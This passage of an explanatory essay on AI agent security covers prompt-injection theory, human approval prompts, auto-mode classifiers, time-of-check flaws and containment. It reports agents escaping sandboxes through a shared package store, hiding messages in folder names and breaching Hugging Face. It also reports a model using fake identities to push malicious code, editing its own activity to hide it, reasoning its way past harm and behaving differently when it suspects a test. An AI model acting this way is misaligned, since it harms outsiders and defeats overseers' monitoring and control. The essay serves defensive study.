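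Parts of the browser's approach could still work. Tool descriptions and saved instruction files usually stay the same between uses, so a developer could approve the text once and have the harness reject any altered version. That would not work for email, because every message is new. For documents that change, Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a source in advance for a limited set of actions. Nadia could let her manager's task list create issues and calendar entries but never send email. An attacker who edited the list could then fill her calendar with nonsense but couldn't get her customers' emails.

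### When an attack looks legitimate

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data misses attacks that contain no instructions. The paper's example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the claim is true, but an email with the same wording is an attack if the claim is false.

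Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyse such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Each norm depends on five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may flow. A customer's complaint may properly go from Nadia to a colleague who will fix the problem, but not to a competitor. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to an agent's actions and describe many injections as false claims about one of the five. For example, the refund email makes a false claim about the conditions, because nobody gave the approval.

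They argue informally that an attacker can always invent a context in which a forbidden action would be appropriate. If the defender makes the agent reject every claim that such a context exists, the agent will also reject the true claims.

The formal version considers two situations in which the agent observes exactly the same things, including the results of any checks it has made. In one, the action is appropriate, and in the other, it serves an attacker. Suppose the agent acts with probability *p* when it observes this evidence. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to

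*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of 1/2 or more. An agent that always makes the same choice is certain to be wrong in one of the situations.

This holds for any way of making the decision. Thinking longer about identical evidence doesn't help even a more capable model, and a fixed policy involves the same choice. In the example of the message to Bob, a false address and a real one may look the same if the assistant can see only the channel. The label check sets *p* to zero, which always stops the attacker but also prevents the assistant from using the address that Bob posted.

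The theorem does not prove that an attacker can always create such a pair of situations, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say in their appendix. Whether an attacker can do so depends on what the agent can verify. If the assistant can look Bob up in a reliable directory, it can tell the false address from the real one. The argument that some ambiguity will always remain is informal. It holds that an attacker can invent any number of stories, and that each method of verification covers only some of them. This is plausible for an assistant that handles all of Nadia's correspondence, but less convincing for an agent that only pays registered suppliers amounts that match existing orders, because that agent can ignore any story in the invoice.

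Under the theorem, a fixed policy can still withstand an attacker's false claims. A rule against sending mail outside the company holds no matter what an email claims, as long as the monitor works. The rule also blocks legitimate mail, and how much this matters depends on how common and how serious it is to block legitimate requests compared with allowing harmful ones. Suppose one in a hundred claims of prior approval is false, acting on a false one costs $10,000, and acting on a true one saves $20. An agent that acted on a hundred such claims would save $1,980 and lose $10,000, so it should refuse them all. If a false claim cost only $500, it should accept them.

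Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show that models also make mistakes when the evidence is sufficient. In 150 scenarios, a user asked an email assistant only to read or summarise messages, and an attacking model tried to make it send an email. The attacker could revise its own email up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to authorise the assistant to reply. The best emails also worked on other models without changes, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

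Newer models may do better, but a simple boundary would have stopped these attacks even with the old ones. The forged authorisation was inside an email, and the user had not asked the assistant to send anything. A CaMeL plan based only on a request for a summary should have no step that sends mail.

Clearer instructions also helped. In another test, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and one that she had not, which was to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

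The remaining claims are those an agent cannot check by itself, such as a customer's statement that Nadia promised him a refund over the phone. No label or directory can show whether she did, and a better model could not determine it either, but the assistant can ask her.

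## When does human approval protect an agent's user?

Asking Nadia about the refund works because she was on the phone call and the assistant wasn't. Designers also ask people to confirm risky actions because a stranger's email can steer a model but shouldn't be able to supply the user's approval. Nadia's answer protects her only if she reads the question, it tells her what will happen, and that is what then happens.

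The prompt "Allow create_payment?" leaves out nearly everything a user needs to decide whether to approve the payment. If the prompt explains that the assistant plans to pay $200 to a customer who claims the user promised him a refund, she can check the claim against her memory. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterwards what happened.

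Phones set a precedent for asking users to approve what software can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an Android developer picks an app's permissions from a fixed list and asks the user to accept them at installation. The user can answer once for the life of the app because the app performs a fixed set of tasks. Even so, people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, according to research cited in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). An agent's tasks change with every request, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so an agent can ask for approval far more often than a phone does.

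### How people answer the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue made testers less likely to refuse, but most missed the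 command even when they were fresh. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

People did better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They answered only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language and included the recipient or amount, whereas Anthropic's testers saw shell commands in the middle of other work. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these conditions mattered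 most.

Some of the approvals in Yan's study may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who reviewed everything. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 but blocked less overreach. Yan assigned some of this group without randomisation, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

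A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. The users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### Asking less often

Making more actions safe enough to run without approval reduces the number of prompts. Claude Code's optional sandbox lets shell commands run freely within chosen folders and connect only to approved servers, and asks the user when a command needs more access. This cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts*. The sandbox needs both limits because without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and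 reach the network.

The 84% figure measures prompts, not prevented harm. An attacker can still use whatever the boundary allows. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also restricts outgoing traffic to a list of domains. The security company PromptArmor got around this restriction because the list included Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor gave the agent the key to an attacker's account and had the agent upload the user's files there.

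Another way is to let a model answer the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews shell commands and other actions that could do damage. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain an injection. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower stage reconsiders anything the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these error rates:

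| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless interruptions but increases the number of dangerous actions missed. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

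In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode allowed, so having both review every command would have stopped 943. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) it is now the starting mode on every plan.

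The comparison is with people clicking through prompts, which is a low standard. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The earlier version missed 81% of the unauthorised actions in 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so this isn't the miss rate for ordinary work, but asking the user would help most when requests are ambiguous.

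Tests of auto mode against prompt injection show little about how much its classifier helps, because few attacks succeed even without it. With auto mode and all other safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. No attack succeeded when Trajectory Labs tested auto mode in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each.

Users also need to know when a model approves an action on their behalf. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot with a permission set to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The only way they found to stop this was to remove access to the tool.

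### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. Meta's rule builds on the lethal trifecta described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which covers only data theft. Meta's third property also includes actions such as deleting a file, so the rule covers damage as well as leaks.

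Nadia's request to summarise a customer's email in the tracker involves all three properties, because the customer wrote the email, the mailbox is private, and editing the tracker changes state. Under the rule, the assistant could search and read without interrupting her, then show her the summary before posting it. She would give approval once, before the step that could cause harm, instead of for every search.

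Her employer could also remove one property, but each choice has a cost and still allows some harm.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | It misunderstands her and deletes the wrong messages |
| Sensitive access | It works in a separate account with none of her mail | A hijacked assistant sends spam to strangers |
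| Changing state or communicating | It reads and summarises but cannot send or edit | An injection makes it leave an urgent deadline out of the summary |

The spam case led to a dispute about the rule. Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without that property can't change anything that matters to its user's security. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

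Ayzenberg's reply protects the user but not the strangers who get the spam. It also makes the rule harder to apply, because a developer must decide which systems matter before counting the properties. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover spam, agents' mistakes or misleading answers.

Starting a new session also may not clear out untrusted input if the agent has a memory that persists between sessions. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT planted instructions that reappeared in every later conversation. An agent with such a memory may be processing untrusted input even if it reads nothing from strangers in the current session.

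The rule identifies tasks that need supervision but doesn't ensure that the supervision works. Meta notes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### When the prompt doesn't show the effect

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command. What "clean" deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The user would see the same prompt in a project where it removes only the build folder and in one where it removes the source code and its entire history.

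*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes how Rehberger used a similar gap against auto mode. He had Claude Code unpack an archive and run code that imported a standard Python module. That module loads another called `struct`, and Python ran the attacker's file of that name from the archive. Rehberger reports that the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

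Wu and colleagues propose approving the effects instead of the command. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files the command reads or changes and which connections it attempts.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, which a language model compares with the user's request.
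4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies also read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside servers. The report showed this behaviour, which wasn't visible in the command. On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, Caper allowed harm in 7.8%, while six existing systems each allowed it in at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

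These tests used a model as the approver, so they don't show how well people would use the reports. The method also depends on being able to undo the command. Caper can restore a deleted folder, but a mail service can't recall a message sent as a trial. For email, the closest equivalent is to show Nadia the final text, attachments and recipients. The harness should take these from the message it is about to send, because a hijacked model could describe a leak as a routine reply.

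### When something changes after approval

Suppose Nadia approves a confidential message to her project's mailing list, and a colleague adds an outside contractor to the list before the assistant sends it. The approval prompt was accurate when she read it, but the message goes to someone she didn't approve. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the system checks a condition and then acts after it has changed.

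Agents are prone to this because they work in steps. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo and judged that 56 could go wrong if something changed between steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a later study that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

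Lilienthal and Hong's most effective remedy was to combine the check and the action into one tool, which cut the average gap in a Slack test from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic detector found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. Combining tools can't close the gap that human approval creates, because a person has to read the prompt between the check and the action, and could take an hour to respond if they are at lunch.

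The harness can instead tie her approval to an exact operation. When she approves a payment, the harness records the payee, account number and amount, and refuses any payment that differs. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that does this with a separate custodian. The custodian holds the credentials, checks that the request matches the operation the user approved, and carries out the operation itself. The approval should also expire and work only once, or a hijacked assistant could repeat the payment.

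An exact record is not enough for the mailing list, because its address stays the same when its members change. The harness could record the individual recipients, or check the list again just before sending and ask Nadia about anyone new. ZTAC, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, takes the second approach for resources in general. It identifies the actual target before granting permission, then checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches that target.

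Exact approvals increase the number of prompts, because permission for one payment doesn't cover the next. Nadia can probably give each request her full attention if she refunds customers twice a month. If she handles fifty refunds a day, her employer would do better to let the assistant pay small refunds that match an existing order and ask her only about the rest.

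## What if the agent breaks the rules without an attacker?

An approval prompt protects Nadia only if the assistant waits for her answer. In the third version of how her emails leaked, the assistant restated the rule against sending customer mail outside the company, then broke it to get an issue closed. Approval prompts, sandboxes and network rules are obstacles to such an agent's goal, and it may look for ways around them.

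In July 2026, agents broke the rules and attacked real people and organisations, though no outsider had hijacked them. Agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, attacked an open-source software project. Better containment could probably have stopped OpenAI's agents, but AISI's agents already had internet access and didn't need to escape.

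### The confined program and the untrustworthy employee

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure the program won't leak it. Even if the program can't use files or messages to do so, it could hide information in its bill, which its owner also sees, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can detect the pattern. Lampson called channels like the second one covert, because they weren't designed to carry information. His simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. If it must call one, that program has to be trusted or confined too.

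Some researchers want to confine AI models in a similar way. The Harvard research centre BKC (2025) describes a design called Guillotine that would cut a powerful model off from outside networks, enforce its limits in hardware and add fail-safes, much like the containment structures of a nuclear power plant.

The comparison with Lampson's program has limits. His program can do only what its author wrote before it ran, but an agent can study a barrier and write new code to get past it. Isolation also suits a program that only does calculations, whereas Nadia's assistant needs access to her mail to be useful.

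Companies can't isolate their employees either, so they limit what each person can reach, keep logs, and require two people for sensitive steps such as large payments. Shah and colleagues borrowed from this practice when they proposed treating a possibly misaligned AI as an untrusted insider. Nadia's assistant is more like an employee than a confined program, because it needs real access, knows the rules, and can appear cooperative while breaking them.

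But access controls are only part of what keeps employees honest. Most also want to keep their salary and reputation and stay out of court. An agent has no savings or career to lose, and a threat of prosecution in its prompt is only text that may or may not change what it does. Requiring two agents to approve a payment also offers less protection than requiring two people, because copies of one model are likely to share the same flaw.

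Employers have some powers over agents that they lack over staff. They can put an agent back in the same situation a hundred times, change one fact, and see whether it acts differently. AISI used such reruns to study why an agent had attacked a stranger. Employers can also retrain an agent or withdraw every copy at once.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked in separate sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a package store that could fetch files from outside. Many sandboxes shared one Artifactory login.

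OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without OpenAI's product system prompts, the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work, or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

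| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the package store. It fails but leaves a file there. Other agents start using the store to exchange notes. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the store. |
| 26 June | Agents make themselves administrators of the store. |
| 4–7 July | Agent traffic crashes the store. OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the store and resumes testing. |
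| 8–9 July | Agents get back online, set up a new message board, and take control of a machine that hosts a sandbox. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face logins and break into the company's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified attacker. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and trigger an alert. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI stops the test, links its agents to the break-in, and discloses the incident. |

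The agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for other internal systems. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, they had administrative access across several clusters. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) adds that they searched the company's Slack messages for their own evaluation and its grader.

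OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the crash in July, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

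In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu and colleagues identify three security principles that were violated. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but the package store could make connections on the agents' behalf, so mediation was incomplete. Access meant for fetching packages allowed arbitrary internet requests, contrary to least privilege. The store also let supposedly isolated agents write to shared storage, which violated secure information flow. Tamper resistance also failed, because the agents became administrators of the service between them and the internet.

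This mistake broke Lampson's rule about helper programs, because OpenAI had confined the agents but not the package store they called. After OpenAI rebuilt the store, the agents wrote their messages in folder names, which nobody had designed for communication.

There was no outside attacker, but the agents influenced one another much as a prompt injection would. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident. Willison (2026) quotes Green's warning that the same ingredients could produce a worm, a program that spreads from one victim to the next. It could travel through the email and shared documents that personal assistants read, rather than through a package store.

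### OpenAI's lessons for security and for alignment

OpenAI drew separate lessons for security and alignment. The security lessons are about withstanding attacks by AI agents. Companies should assume that such agents will find unknown flaws, share their discoveries, and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. Least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are still essential, but no single control is fully reliable, so each goal needs several independent controls. Companies should also keep testing their defences with their own attacking agents, because routine changes can open new gaps.

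The alignment lessons concern why the agents attacked at all. OpenAI found that similar behaviour had been rewarded in training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The agent was rewarded in cases like this, which made such behaviour more likely. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Nadia's assistant learned to pursue closed issues in much the same way.

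Impossible tasks made the rule-breaking worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI believes the idea of a message board came partly from training with an official collaboration tool, which taught the models that cooperating with other agents is useful.

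After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using a production harness and system prompt could reduce that rate more than 100-fold compared with the simpler prompts used in research. The experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's harness and prompt in one passage but to Codex's in another.

To estimate how many incidents to expect, an employer needs to know the rate without the production prompt as well as the size of the reduction. If that rate were 20%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.2%, or two compromises in every thousand runs. In July, agents quickly spread useful discoveries, so even one or two compromises could have mattered.

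The result is still good evidence that the models could respect a stated boundary. The system prompt is a model-level defence because it works only if the model follows it. The production harness may have contributed too, and OpenAI doesn't report the effects of the prompt and the harness separately.

OpenAI also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A newer monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

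Its new response plan covers alignment, safety and security together, because incidents like this one don't fit neatly into the older categories. In June, the responders had found the unauthorised network activity, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other.

### Can anyone contain a capable agent?

Some people conclude from such incidents that a sufficiently capable agent will escape any system, while others think containment failed only because OpenAI applied known principles badly.

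There is good evidence for the pessimistic view. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws, and they were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on its test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from a virtual machine, software that imitates a separate computer. The firm concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills because the machine offers too many places to attack, including those added by a display.

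But an ordinary virtual machine and a general-purpose package store are both large, complicated targets. On 9 July an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out by exploiting the package store instead. A store that held only preselected packages and could not make outside requests would have given the agent much less to exploit. Such a store would also come closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely. OpenAI removed the package store, Artifactory, from its research sandboxes after the incident.

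Some evidence also supports the view that OpenAI applied known principles badly. Many sandboxes shared a login, and staff left a known flaw in the operating system unpatched for weeks. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the compromised machine without fixing that flaw, which the agents later used to reach the research cluster. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that such failures do not mean that containment is inherently ineffective, though they accept that it is difficult to build and check, especially when it depends on large services.

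Poor application is not the only cause, however, because staff cannot install a patch for a flaw that nobody has discovered. Hindsight also makes it easy to blame almost any escape on a neglected principle, as with the eleven attacks on deployed agents.

OpenAI's recommendation to use independent controls would help, but it has limits when many agents keep trying. Suppose an agent must defeat three controls to escape and has a 10% chance of defeating each one. If the failures are independent, its chance of escaping in one run is

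0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

As with repeated injection attempts, a 0.1% chance of escape per run means about a 63% chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs. If the agent that escapes tells the others how, their chances of escaping rise well above 0.1%. OpenAI's agents did share their methods. A company running many agents therefore has to keep them from communicating and stop them all when one gets through the first control, while the other two controls still hold.

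The incidents are a strong reason not to rely on an ordinary virtual machine to contain the most capable models. They provide much less evidence about a small, purpose-built boundary, which may contain the agent far better but will also let it do less.

### Harm without an escape

Even a perfect boundary can't prevent harm through an action it permits. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

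In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. None of the agents had tried to break out of the sandbox.

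AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. After reading the published prompt, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. AISI's written instructions hardly forbade the attack, but the agent clearly failed to do what AISI intended. The agent also tried to disguise earlier activity, which makes it hard to argue that it was just taking its instructions literally.

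A mistake in some prompts made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, which may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. But the mistake can't fully explain the attacks, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs with the correct instructions.

CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. AISI's agents needed to reach public websites but didn't need to create accounts or send messages. A policy that allowed downloads and blocked those actions would probably have stopped the attack. AISI is now adding finer network access controls to its simulated networks. Nadia's employer would find this remedy harder to use because her assistant has to send messages to be useful.

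Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Those agents had a better reason than AISI's to think their targets were not real.

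As agents get more access, each failure can do more damage, even if failures become rarer. Training had made Claude's failures less likely by May 2026, when Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described it as routine to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company would have rejected that idea a year earlier.

### Rerunning the attack

AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up investigation in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They took the summary of its work so far, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. In separate trials, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

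With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the task. It still attacked in every trial, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 trials. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or the user's request, where the model might give it more weight. Of the other six models tested, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they recognised the harm when asked.

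Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, on weak grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding agent, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at completing the task, though they lacked access to the training data that could confirm it.

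This matters for monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit about trying to deceive automated graders, which makes them relatively easy to catch. Mythos 5 instead wrote a justification for its action. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. A monitor that checked for actions such as creating a fake account would not depend on the model's explanation.

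The researchers then built 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason recorded in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
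| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 scored zero mainly because it judged that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 scored zero mainly because it expected an attack to be too difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if it had an easier target or better tools.

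### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models attacked far less often in AISI's simulations, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

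Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results when they asked the models afterwards what the test was for. Mythos 5 recognised it as at least partly a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The newer Claude models were much more likely to recognise it. The researchers therefore can't be confident that those models would behave as well if the situation didn't look like a test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *r*₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and *r*₂ its rate in the others. The tester observes

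*r* = *s* · *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) · *r*₂.

If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, *r*₁ is zero, and

*r*₂ = *r* / (1 − *s*).

If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 90% of runs, then a 1% rate of misbehavior across all runs means a 10% rate in the runs without suspicion. Even a perfect score may be weak evidence. Zero failures in 100 independent runs would normally be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If only ten of those runs were free of suspicion, the upper limit on the rate without suspicion would be about 26%.

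Testers can't solve this by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, because the model may suspect one without saying so. The remaining runs may also differ from the discarded ones in other ways, for example by offering fewer opportunities to misbehave.

Suspicion can also make a test exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its victims are simulated may attack when it would spare real people. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of their runs. The results were in fact fabricated, so the 32% in the table may overstate what the model would do on the real internet.

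Still, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. In July, Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated, but the maintainer was real. A model that attacks whenever it can persuade itself that nobody involved is real is dangerous if it does so easily.

Because alignment evidence is so uncertain, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Testing the environment is somewhat easier than testing alignment, because a tester can order the model to break out. If the model really tries and fails, the tester has learned something about the boundary, even if the model knew it was a test. A tester can't measure alignment this way, because an alignment test has to show what the model does when nobody has told it to misbehave.

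## Does agent security need a discipline of its own?

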